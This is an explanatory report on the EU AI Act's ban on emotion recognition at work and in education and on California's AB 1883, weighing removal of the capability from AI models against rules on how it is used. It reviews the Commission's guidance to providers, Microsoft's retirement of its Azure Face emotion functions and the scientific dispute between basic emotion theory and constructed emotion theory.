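# Can Removing Emotion Recognition from AI Enforce the Bans on Its Use at Work and School?

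## What the laws forbid and how machines infer emotion

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotion from signals such as the face, voice, posture, typing rhythm or words. Companies sell specialist software that does this. General-purpose AI models, which serve many tasks and now often take images and sound as well as text, can also do it when a user asks. The European Union has banned the practice at work and in education since 2 February 2025, with some exceptions. California enacted a ban for workplaces on 30 September 2026. There are two broad ways to enforce such bans. Developers could remove the ability to infer emotion from their models, so that no employer or school could use it, or the ability could remain and enforcement would depend on rules about its use.

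Suppose a call centre runs recordings of its agents through software that scores their mood. A supervisor sees that one agent sounded irritated for much of the morning and raises it at the agent's next review. This is illegal in the EU. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission's official reading of the ban, lists tracking call-centre employees' emotions by webcam and voice as an example of a banned practice. If the company scores only its customers, the ban does not apply, though other rules do. The same program can score both groups. Deleting its ability to detect anger would therefore stop the lawful use along with the unlawful one, while enforcing a rule on use requires catching a supervisor who quietly switches the software from the customers' audio to the agents'.

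### From a recording to a mood score

A specialist voice system records the call, separates the agent's speech from the customer's and cuts the audio into slices a few hundredths of a second long. It then computes numerical measurements of the sound, called features. These include pitch, loudness, the spread of energy across high and low frequencies and, over a whole sentence, speaking rate and the length of pauses. A face system finds the face in each video frame, locates points such as the eyelids and the corners of the mouth, and measures how far they have moved. In many newer systems, a neural network works out its own numerical features from the raw sound or image, and even the developers may struggle to explain what each one measures.

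To turn those numbers into an emotion, developers collect many clips, some performed by actors and some taken from real conversations, and have human annotators label each one as angry, happy, neutral and so on. A program called a classifier then adjusts its internal weights until its labels match the annotators' as often as possible. The trained classifier therefore predicts the label an annotator would choose. Scientists dispute whether that label matches what the speaker felt.

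For a new clip the classifier computes a raw score *s* for each emotion and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where *k* is one emotion and the sum runs over all the emotions on the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clip scores 2 for anger, 1 for neutral and 0 for happiness. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1, so the output is 67% anger, 24% neutral and 9% happiness. Other systems skip the labels and give two numbers: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to agitated. An angry agent would come out low on valence and high on arousal, a bored one low on both.

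The product around the classifier averages these outputs over a shift, shows them on a dashboard, or raises an alert when anger passes a threshold. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes an example of such a product, a call-centre system that evaluates the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to gauge their satisfaction and to decide when to hand an angry caller to a human agent.

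A general-purpose model needs none of this special preparation. It converts the recording into a representation, the internal numbers that encode any input, and uses it to generate a text answer. Its training data contain a vast number of passages and captions in which people describe how somebody looks, sounds or feels, and the model learns those associations during training. An employer can therefore upload a call, ask how irritated the agent sounds on a scale from 0 to 10, and get a number back. The typed instruction replaces the labelled clips and the purpose-built classifier, so the employer doesn't need a vendor of emotion software.

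The employer can also upload a transcript of the call and ask for the agent's mood from the words alone, a small change technically but a large one in EU law.

### The EU ban, condition by condition

The EU's AI Act lists forbidden practices in Article 5. Point (1)(f) concerns "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education institutions. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, and the ban applies only where all of them hold:

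1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in the area of the workplace or of an education institution.
4. Its intended purpose is neither medical nor a matter of safety.

The first condition makes both providers and deployers answerable. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The firm that sells the mood-scoring software is a provider and the call centre is a deployer, and each can break the ban separately. The Act exempts many open-source systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that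 under the amended text this exemption does not cover any system that falls under Article 5.

The text of the ban does not spell out the second condition. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system", for the rest of the Act, as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission reads this definition into the ban, so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This reading is probably right but still open to challenge, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

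The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, the data need not identify the person. Faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm all qualify, but written words do not. An employer therefore breaks the ban if its software infers that a worker is upset from how she types, but not if it relies on what she wrote. The European Commission's example of the text exclusion is software that gauges the tone of an article, but its reasoning extends to a worker's emails and chat messages.

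The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, gives an open-ended list that includes happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt. Inferring intentions also counts, and a vendor cannot avoid the definition by relabelling its output as an "angry attitude". The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage firm may monitor its drivers for drowsiness.

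Recital 18 also distinguishes an expression from the emotion behind it. Software may detect that somebody is smiling, frowning or whispering, and a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera. Inferring that the person is happy is emotion recognition. It would also be emotion recognition to infer from a missing smile that an employee is angry with customers, or from a student's voice and gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent.

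This distinction is clear on paper but slight in practice. A dashboard might report only that an agent raised her voice six times and did not smile. The software infers no emotion, but a supervisor reading the report can do so in a second. Automating that last step changes the legal position, because the European Commission treats a readily apparent expression as covered once a system uses it to infer an emotion. For example, an employer might have one program produce a transcript with notes such as "raised voice" and have a language model judge the agent's mood from the annotated text. The language model receives only text, but the inference still starts from the voice, so the arrangement would probably fall under the ban. The Commission takes a similar approach in its 2026 draft on high-risk systems, which counts several AI systems that serve a joint purpose as one to stop firms from escaping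 the rules by splitting a product into parts.

In Recital 44, the lawmakers cite doubts about the science of emotion recognition and the risk of discrimination and intrusion. The European Commission explains the third condition, which limits the ban to work and education, by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or institutions and students. The Commission interprets both work and education broadly. A workplace can be a warehouse, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes public and private institutions at every level, vocational training, and admissions testing.

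Several of the examples in the guidelines come in pairs that fall on either side of the line:

| Setting | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking agents' anger by webcam and voice | Tracking callers' anger; training agents with results that never reach HR or affect their jobs |
| Language-learning app with emotion recognition | A school requires its students to use it | A learner uses it outside any education institution |
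| Online exam | Eye tracking that also detects anxiety | Eye tracking that only follows the gaze, for instance to spot forbidden notes |
| Teaching | Inferring students' interest and attention | Role-play for trainee actors or teachers, with no bearing on their grades |

Examining the software would be enough to tell whether the use is banned only in the exam row. In the other rows, the software on both sides could be identical, and an inspector would have to find out who required the app, whose voice went into the system or where the results went. This is a problem for enforcing the ban through the design of the model.

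A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines supports a broader reading. When a provider places a system on the market, the condition that it infers emotions can also be met if "the technology is capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, this could cover many general-purpose models, since a model that accepts sound or images can usually produce some assessment of how a person feels. But the definition in Article 3(39), which the guidelines also treat as relevant to the ban, depends on a system's purpose, and the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that never offers its model for reading workers' moods can therefore reasonably argue that it has not marketed a forbidden system. An employer that uses the model this way cannot rely on that argument, because the ban covers use separately.

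### What stays legal in Europe, and from when it carries duties

Biometric emotion recognition that falls outside the ban is lawful in the EU but "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy and for assessing and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's 2026 draft gives several examples: police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", cameras that gauge the mood of a concert crowd, a game that measures its players' frustration, and a smartwatch that tells only its owner how he feels. AI companions that work through language are not in themselves high-risk, but one that reads emotions from voice or video calls may be.

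Nobody has to meet those requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Lawmakers said they did this because the technical standards and national bodies needed for compliance were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard for high-risk systems was out by October 2026.

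Systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Neither this provision nor the delay affects the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, which already applies to old and new systems. The delay also doesn't cover the Act's separate transparency requirements for emotion recognition, which are in another chapter. For now, scoring a call-centre agent's mood is forbidden, while companies selling software that scores the caller's mood have another year before the main duties begin, and perhaps longer if they don't change its design significantly.

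### California's AB 1883

California's law is much shorter. Assemblymember Isaac Bryan wrote the bill, AB 1883, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The enacted text, available in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1883*, 2026), adds a handful of sections to the state's Labor Code. Its main provision prohibits employers from using workplace surveillance tools that include AI to recognise an employee's emotional state or to make inferences or predictions about it. It also prohibits them from using such tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the activity of an employee's nervous system.

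An "employer" is anyone who, directly or through others, employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions. The term covers labour contractors and the firms that hire through them, as well as state and local government, the University of California and school districts. A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system or device that collects employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than a person watching directly. The listed examples include cameras, microphones, location trackers and time-tracking software.

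The law lets employers use surveillance tools "to ensure safety" but does not define that phrase. A second exemption covers work on aircraft, defence and space products where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. The enacted sections give no start date. The law firm Wiley notes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* that California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they provide otherwise, so this one would start on 1 January 2027.

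The bill began by restricting tools for what they could do and ended by restricting what employers could use them for. The first draft would have stopped employers from using certain tools for any purpose, including any tool that "incorporates facial, gait, or emotion recognition technology". Later versions replaced this with a list of forbidden purposes, and the final text, as CalMatters reproduces it, keeps only the two that concern emotions and neural data. An employer in California may therefore own a camera system that can read emotions, provided it does not use the system on employees for that. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg likewise stresses in *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* that the law does not restrict workplace surveillance in general.

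AB 1883 is narrower than the EU ban in most respects. It regulates employers but not sellers, so vendors may still offer mood-scoring software in the state. It does not protect students as such, so a university could score the attention of students in a lecture hall without violating it, but not if the same camera also scored the lecturer. Job applicants also seem to be excluded, because the law defines an employee as someone an employer employs, whereas the EU ban covers recruitment.

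The Californian wording goes further than the EU's in one respect, because it does not require biometric data and its definition of a surveillance tool expressly includes collecting employees' communications. Software that reads workers' chat messages and flags the frustrated ones infers an emotional state from communications, so on a plain reading it is unlawful in California but falls outside the EU ban. An employer could argue for a narrower reading. In the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, its author describes emotion recognition as a technology that uses biometric data, which suggests that he had faces and voices in mind. The words of the statute favour the wider reading, but no court has yet decided between them.

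### Capability removal, usage policies and withdrawn features

Capability removal means changing a model, its training data or its inputs so that it can no longer infer emotions, whoever uses it. The maker of the call-centre software might retrain its voice model without the emotion labels, or flatten pitch and loudness before the sound reaches the model. The developer of a general-purpose model might train the finished model further to try to remove the skill. If a determined employer can still get a usable mood score out of the model, the developer has not removed the capability. By this standard, a model that has learned to refuse questions about people's feelings still has the capability, because refusal only changes what it will answer.

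A usage policy is a provider's contractual rule on what customers may do with a model, along with any monitoring and sanctions used to enforce it. It does not change the model's abilities. For example, a provider might forbid its business customers to score employees' moods, then monitor for violations and close the accounts of those it catches. The policy applies alongside the law and can be stricter or looser. It binds only the provider's customers, and the provider, not a public authority, decides how closely to monitor them.

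Companies also sometimes withdraw a product feature, which does not necessarily remove the capability behind it. Suppose the call-centre vendor deletes the mood score from its dashboard. Supervisors can no longer see the score, and the vendor can truthfully announce that its product has stopped offering emotion recognition, but the voice model is unchanged. If the model still computes the score internally, the vendor can restore the display with an update, and a customer with access to the model's other outputs may be able to rebuild the score without the vendor's help. The withdrawal also does not stop customers from buying the function elsewhere.

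EU lawmakers have combined these approaches in a related ban. The Digital Omnibus added a prohibition on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In its Recital 12, the European Parliament and Council wrote that this ban should not keep providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. For systems not intended to make such material, they asked instead for reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The possible measures they listed include cleaning training data and refusal training, as well as usage restrictions and abuse detection. Article 5(1)(f) has no comparable passage on safeguards. It prohibits inferring workers' and students' emotions but does not prescribe whether a provider should prevent this by altering the model or by controlling the customer.

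## The positions: remove the ability, restrict its use, or reject the technology

Under Article 5(1)(f), providers can choose between altering the model and restricting how customers use it, and people disagree about which is better. Some engineers want to build systems that cannot read emotions. Lawmakers in the EU and California have mostly restricted how people may use systems that have this ability. A group of human rights organisations and researchers thinks neither approach goes far enough, because it considers emotion recognition unsound and wants it off the market.

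Removal is the least developed of these ideas as a policy. Its main supporters were building or selling software in 2020 and 2022, before either ban became law. They were not trying to enforce workplace rules, but their reasoning still applies to the bans.

### Remove the ability

Removing the ability prevents misuse even by an employer who is willing to break the rules. A supervisor at the call centre can ignore the vendor's contract and hope that nobody notices, but cannot get a mood score from a program that is unable to produce one. Removal also affects every customer at once, whereas an authority has to enforce a rule on use one workplace at a time.

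This argument is stronger because emotion recognition can be used secretly. The software can run on a recording long after the call has ended, without the agent knowing. National authorities can act on a complaint or on their own initiative, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an early 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But an agent can't complain about a score she doesn't know exists. Even if she finds out, she will struggle to contest it. She can use a payslip to prove that her employer underpaid her, but she has no similar record to prove that she wasn't irritated during a call. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights (EDRi), argue that people have no way to disprove what such a system reports about them. They conclude that the EU should ban the technology altogether, but their point supports removal just as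 well.

Software can also acquire the ability without anyone intending it. In *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) found that a neural network trained only to identify people from photographs produced face representations with enough information to classify expressions too. An office that installs face recognition to open its doors may therefore already have much of what it needs to read the moods of people entering.

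Peña and colleagues gave several reasons for training alternative representations meant to leave the expression out. People may want to keep their emotions private, or to prevent others from running emotion recognition on them without their consent. Face analysis software inherits human biases and can perform badly on groups underrepresented in the training data. They also cited European data protection law, which encourages developers to build privacy into a technology when they create it.

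Lawyers call this last idea data protection by design. Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires it of the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller must take technical and organisational measures to put data protection principles into practice, both when it chooses its tools and while it uses them. One of these principles is data minimisation, which means processing no more personal data than the purpose requires. Opening an office door for an employee requires knowing who she is but not how she feels. On this argument, the employer should prefer a system whose representation of her face contains no information about her expression.

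Article 25 does not go as far as requiring removal. The call centre is a controller, but the company that trained the model usually is not, at least for its customers' recordings. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that the article does not directly address software producers, whom lawmakers only wanted to encourage. The guidelines add that it does not require any specific technical measure. A suitable measure can be anything from advanced technology to basic staff training, provided that it works and the controller can show that it does. An employer could therefore comply either by tightly controlling a model that can recognise emotions or by buying one that can't.

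The argument could become stronger as technology improves. Controllers must take account of the state of the art, and the EDPB warns that a measure that once gave enough protection may later fall short. It also says controllers may consider cost when choosing between measures, but may not use it as an excuse for having none. If emotion-blind face recognition became a standard product and identified people as well as the ordinary kind, an employer that bought the ordinary kind might have to justify its choice to a regulator. Vendors would then have a commercial reason to supply the blind version. This is a guess about how regulators would apply the article, and it depends on the products working.

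Microsoft took the best-known commercial step in this direction in June 2022, when it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire the Azure Face functions that inferred people's emotional states. It also retired those that detected gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

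Microsoft gave three reasons specific to emotion. It cited privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and said that the link between facial expression and emotional state does not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also feared that customers would use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. In a companion post, Microsoft (2022) wrote that it would no longer provide "open-ended API access" to the technology. An API lets a customer's own program use a service, in this case by submitting an image of a face and getting back a predicted emotion.

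By including smiles, Microsoft withdrew more than the EU ban covers. But it only took the retired functions off general sale. It considered them valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios" and planned to keep using them in applications such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Microsoft also continued to sell face recognition, but from the same day new rules required customers to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for, and the company would approve only certain uses.

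Andrew McStay, a researcher on emotion technology, doubted that Microsoft had given up much. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, he pointed out that the retirement covered only Azure Face, and that the company had promised only careful analysis of its other emotion systems. He suspected that Azure's emotion function was easy to drop because it did not work and was damaging Microsoft's reputation. The company had filed a patent in 2020 for a system that scores meetings partly on participants' emotional expressions, and it had developed a tool that picks out expressive audience members for the speaker on a video call. McStay wanted Microsoft to stop processing data about emotion in all its products.

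### Restrict its use

The same computation can produce a lawful inference in one setting and an unlawful one in another. A recording may not show who employs the speaker or how the score will be used. The European Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately. The provider must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but the user has none of a deployer's duties. If a manager used the same software on her team, she would break the ban. The two cases differ only in the relationship between the people involved. The user knows that relationship and the provider often does not, so supporters of rules on use conclude that the law should bind the party that knows the setting.

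EU lawmakers wrote much of Article 5 on this principle. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the article prohibits practices, not technology, and contrasts it with the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which classifies the systems themselves. This is broadly right, but Article 5(1)(f) also binds sellers, so a company that markets software for scoring employees' moods breaks the ban even if no employer uses it. California's AB 1883 follows the principle more closely because it regulates only what employers do.

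A rule on use also applies whatever software the employer picks, while removal affects only the models whose developers take part. Even if every large provider removed emotion recognition from its next model, a call centre could still download an older one or find a vendor that had kept the feature. Only a rule on use would make that unlawful. In the EU, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large firm has reason to restrain its supervisors even when an inspection is unlikely.

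That deterrent works only if violators have some chance of being caught. Authorities could enforce the EU's prohibitions from August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that none had yet announced any action under Article 5. This could mean that companies were complying or that nobody was catching those that were not.

A rule that depends on purpose also gives companies a reason to misdescribe the purpose. In January 2025, Privacy International, EDRi and other rights groups warned that companies would pass off emotion recognition as health and safety tools to escape the EU ban, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. For example, a vendor might sell a stress monitor for accident prevention but let managers use the results to judge workers' attitudes. Removing the capability would prevent this, but it would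 also take the monitor away from firms that really use it to prevent accidents.

### Reject the technology

Some critics object to treating emotion recognition as a useful ability that needs careful handling. *AI Now Report 2018* (2018), from the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that claims for "affect recognition" lacked robust evidence and often recalled phrenology and physiognomy, the discredited practices of reading character from the skull and the face. The institute used the term for technology claimed to detect emotions and other inner states, such as personality and mental health. Its *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) asked regulators to ban the technology in important decisions about people's lives, and companies to stop deploying it until the ban was in place. The institute made this its top priority because there was still time to prevent widespread adoption, according to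 its *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions*.

Its proposal was still a rule on use, but it was much broader than the EU's and would cover insurance pricing and the assessment of patients' pain as well as hiring and student performance. ARTICLE 19, a British organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, went further after studying the market in China. Its *Emotion recognition technology report* calls the technology pseudoscientific and urges people to campaign against its design, development, sale and use. The study itself demanded a legal ban on all four, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*.

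The scientific objection is mainly to basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions are distinct evolved kinds, each with characteristic expressions and bodily responses. Marda and Jakubowska write that most commercial software for reading faces relies on this theory and that the evidence contradicts it. If they are right, better training cannot solve the problem, because a classifier might match its annotators' labels more often without getting better at identifying what the person feels.

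On this view, a developer cannot remove a model's ability to recognise emotions, because the model could never tell what a worker feels. The developer would only be stopping it from attaching emotion words to faces and voices. A company that advertised this as removing emotion recognition would imply that the product used to work.

Peña and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that no universal code links facial movements to emotions, and that faces alone do not always reveal what people feel. But they argue that facial movements convey a lot of information, some of it about emotional states, and that hiding this information protects privacy. Developers can also describe their target more modestly, as a classifier's ability to predict which label an annotator would choose. A classifier can have this ability whether or not the label is true, and a supervisor can punish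 someone because of that label.

Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argues for a total ban on grounds that do not depend on the technology's accuracy. If police detain a protester because software flagged her as aggressive, she suffers the consequences whether or not the software was right. Mistakes may also fall more heavily on some people, and the digital rights group cites a study in which emotion recognition systems assigned more negative emotions to Black people. Workers who believe that a system is monitoring them will change their behaviour to get favourable readings. Access Now gives the example of Canon, which fitted its Chinese offices with cameras that let only smiling workers into certain rooms. The group feared that employers might go on to pay bonuses for measured happiness or punish bad moods.

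For the same reason, Access Now criticized the European Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft classed emotion recognition as high-risk only in policing and border control, and for most other uses required only that people be told about it. Access Now replied that people's ignorance of the technology was not the main source of harm. For example, a worker who knows that a camera is scoring her mood still has to manage her expressions.

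The Canon example is also a problem for removal. A camera at a door only needs to detect a smile, so workers would still have to smile to get in even if a developer removed every emotion label. The system would probably fall outside the EU ban too, as long as it inferred nothing from the smile.

Even campaigners for a total ban have allowed exceptions. In a joint statement published by ARTICLE 19 (2023), EDRi, Access Now and other groups asked the European Parliament to ban the inference of emotions and mental states from physical, physiological, behavioural and biometric data. But EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, which collects civil society's proposed amendments, combines a comprehensive prohibition with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for disabled people. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the charge that emotion recognition is pseudoscience. If the output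 is worthless, disabled people need protection from it as much as anyone. The exemption makes more sense if the main concern is power, because someone who runs the software for herself can doubt the result or switch it off, while a worker whose manager runs it cannot.

Technical progress would also weaken an argument about rights less than one about accuracy. In the Emotional AI Lab statement, McStay expects the industry to interpret expressions alongside heart rate, location and who a person is with. He does not think this guarantees accuracy, but he warns critics not to neglect other rights, such as mental integrity.

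The campaigners did not get their total ban. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and others, they complain that European companies may still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. The ban does not protect a call-centre agent outside the EU from software built in Europe. Removing the ability might, since the model would lack it wherever it was sold, but a vendor could keep a second version for export.

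### What the European Commission expects of providers

Supporters of removal and supporters of rules on use can both cite paragraphs 39 to 41 of the 2025 guidelines, where the European Commission explains how the prohibitions apply to general-purpose AI systems. The Commission states that the prohibitions cover any AI system, whether or not it has a particular purpose, and that each party should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

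Paragraph 40 supports building protection into the product. Providers should not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. They should build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, where these are feasible and proportionate. They should also prohibit such uses in their contracts and give customers suitable instructions, and deployers must not bypass the safeguards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises its clients that providers have to anticipate how people might use their systems, including general-purpose ones. A provider could easily foresee an employer asking a chatbot how irritated an agent sounds, so an authority could rely on this paragraph alone to ask why the provider's model answers such questions.

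In paragraph 41, the European Commission says that some prohibitions, including the one on emotion recognition, depend on a very specific purpose. In such cases, providers "may have limited possibilities" to add other preventive measures and will rely mainly on instructions, information and restrictions on use. For example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know where customers use this function, or whether the exception for medical and safety reasons applies. The provider may still exclude the banned uses in its terms. It should act if it learns, from a report or from checks on a platform it runs, that a particular customer is breaking the ban. It may also monitor for such misuse where appropriate, but not by watching everything its customers do.

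In paragraph 40, the Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their contract terms, but in the emotion example it writes only that they "may nevertheless" do so. The general expectation probably still holds, because paragraph 41 also treats restricting prohibited use as one of the main measures left to the provider. But a provider without such a clause could cite the weaker wording.

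The guidelines therefore call for the provider of a general-purpose system to set suitable terms and instructions and to respond to known misuse. They do not require the provider to remove the ability to infer emotions, but they do not rule this out, because "limited possibilities" describes what providers can do now, and that may change. If a developer found a cheap way to remove emotion inference without harming lawful users, it would be harder to argue that removal was not feasible or proportionate. Removal would be harder to justify as proportionate if it deprived many lawful users of something they need.

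The relief in paragraph 41 does not fit every provider. A vendor that sells mood scoring to human resources departments knows how it will be used. A vendor whose product scores callers knows that a supervisor might use it on the agents, and could guard against this without removing the scoring ability, for instance by designing the product to accept only the customer's side of the call. The developer of a downloadable model has fewer options because it cannot watch what customers do on their own computers. It can write restrictions into the licence or change the model before release. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the guidelines discuss general-purpose systems but not the models underneath them, which makes the position of a developer that supplies only a model even less clear.

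Footnote 152, about technology "capable of inferring emotions", gives weaker support for removal than it appears to, because it loosens only one of the ban's four conditions. The link to work or education must still hold. Reading the footnote as a ban on selling any capable model would also conflict with paragraph 41, where the European Commission advises the provider of a system that can infer emotions on how to prevent misuse, without suggesting that it withdraw the system. More plausibly, the footnote is meant for vendors that sell a workplace product with the emotion function switched off and leave the customer to turn it on, though the Commission does not explain what it meant.

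EU lawmakers have imposed a firmer duty on providers of image generators. A new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban also covers placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported when lawmakers reached their deal in May. For emotion recognition, the expectation that providers build in safeguards comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Commission itself doubts how much such safeguards can do.

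### Four questions

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether emotions are distinct enough for a developer to identify and remove; if they are not, developers can at most suppress a set of labels. The second is whether removal works, and whether it lasts after a customer retrains the model or rewords a request. The third is what lawful users of emotion recognition, such as the autistic user in the Commission's example, would lose. The fourth is whether an authority can check if a model still has the ability, and whether it can check how an employer has used the model.

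## Are emotions distinct enough to be a target?

A developer who wants to remove emotion recognition from a model first has to decide what an emotion is. Psychologists have argued about this for a century. Some think anger, fear and a few others are distinct biological states that cause recognisable changes in the face and body. Others think they are categories people learn, and that two episodes of anger may have little in common except the name. The EU's lawmakers expressed doubts about the science in Recital 44 but did not take a side. The largest reviews of the evidence concern faces and bodily responses such as heart rate, so they are less directly relevant to software that analyses voices.

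### Basic emotion theory

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, is the best-known defender of basic emotion theory. In its classic form, it covers six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. According to the theory, each evolved to deal with a recurring problem, such as an attack or rotten food.

The theory allows each emotion's pattern of expression and bodily response to vary somewhat. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, compare the proposed pattern to a fingerprint. Two prints from the same finger differ with the pressure and the surface, but an examiner can still tell whose they are. Similarly, annoyance, frustration and aggravation belong to one family, and their shared features should distinguish them from the fear family. Ekman and his followers attribute larger differences to outside influences such as "display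 rules", a culture's norms about who may show which feelings and when. On this account, a call-centre agent who smiles while a customer insults her is angry in the ordinary way but hiding it.

Ekman's most famous evidence comes from the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had little contact with the West when he visited them in the 1960s. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen told Fore adults a short story, showed them three photographs of posed faces and asked which face fitted. Psychologists call this a forced-choice design because participants can only pick from the answers offered. In the disgust stories, somebody was looking at something he disliked or something that smelled bad. Depending on the version, 77% or 89% of adults chose the disgust face over two other negative ones, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

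Ekman also asked Fore people to show how their own faces would look in such a story. He filmed nine of them, and 34 American students watched the films and chose one of six emotion words for each face. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, the students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, still describes this as high accuracy, which is fair for happiness and sadness but not for fear. Barrett and colleagues also report that, until 2008, the claim that humans everywhere recognise the six emotions relied largely on just three papers about four isolated groups of people.

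Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his frequent collaborator Alan Cowen have since broadened the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, an online exchange between rival theorists, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch, and in how an expression changes over time. Keltner's list has grown to more than twenty emotions, including awe, embarrassment, pride and sympathy.

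The borders between these emotions are no longer sharp either. In 2017 Cowen and Keltner sorted the feelings people reported in response to about 2,000 short videos into 27 categories. Neighbouring categories blended gradually into each other, for example from anxiety to fear to horror. This version of the theory fits human behaviour better than the classic one, but it is also harder to refute, because an emotion that does not show in the face might still show in the voice.

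### The theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and the lead author of the 2019 review, rejects the idea that each emotion has a core pattern. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) outlines her theory of constructed emotion, which assumes that the brain exists mainly to guide action. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and what the body will need, and checks these predictions against signals from the senses and from inside the body, such as the heartbeat. This process produces simple feelings that vary in how pleasant and how agitated they are. The brain makes sense of these feelings using concepts the person has learned from experience and from other people, and the result is an emotion.

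A call-centre agent whose heart is pounding may experience this as anger if a customer has just insulted her, or as anxiety if her supervisor is listening in. According to Barrett, the concept the agent applies helps make the episode anger or anxiety, rather than just naming an emotion she already has. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a paper from October 2026, warns against a looser version of this idea, in which emotions are simply errors in the brain's predictions. The brain uses such errors to revise its estimates, and the emotion is the state it infers.

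Some experiments fit this picture. *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) cites findings that a frustrating situation makes people feel worse if they are hungry, and that a stressful speech upsets them less after researchers block part of the body's arousal response. These findings are good evidence that the state of the body affects how bad people feel, but weaker evidence that learned concepts turn the feeling into anger or anxiety, since a basic emotion theorist can also accept that hunger makes people irritable.

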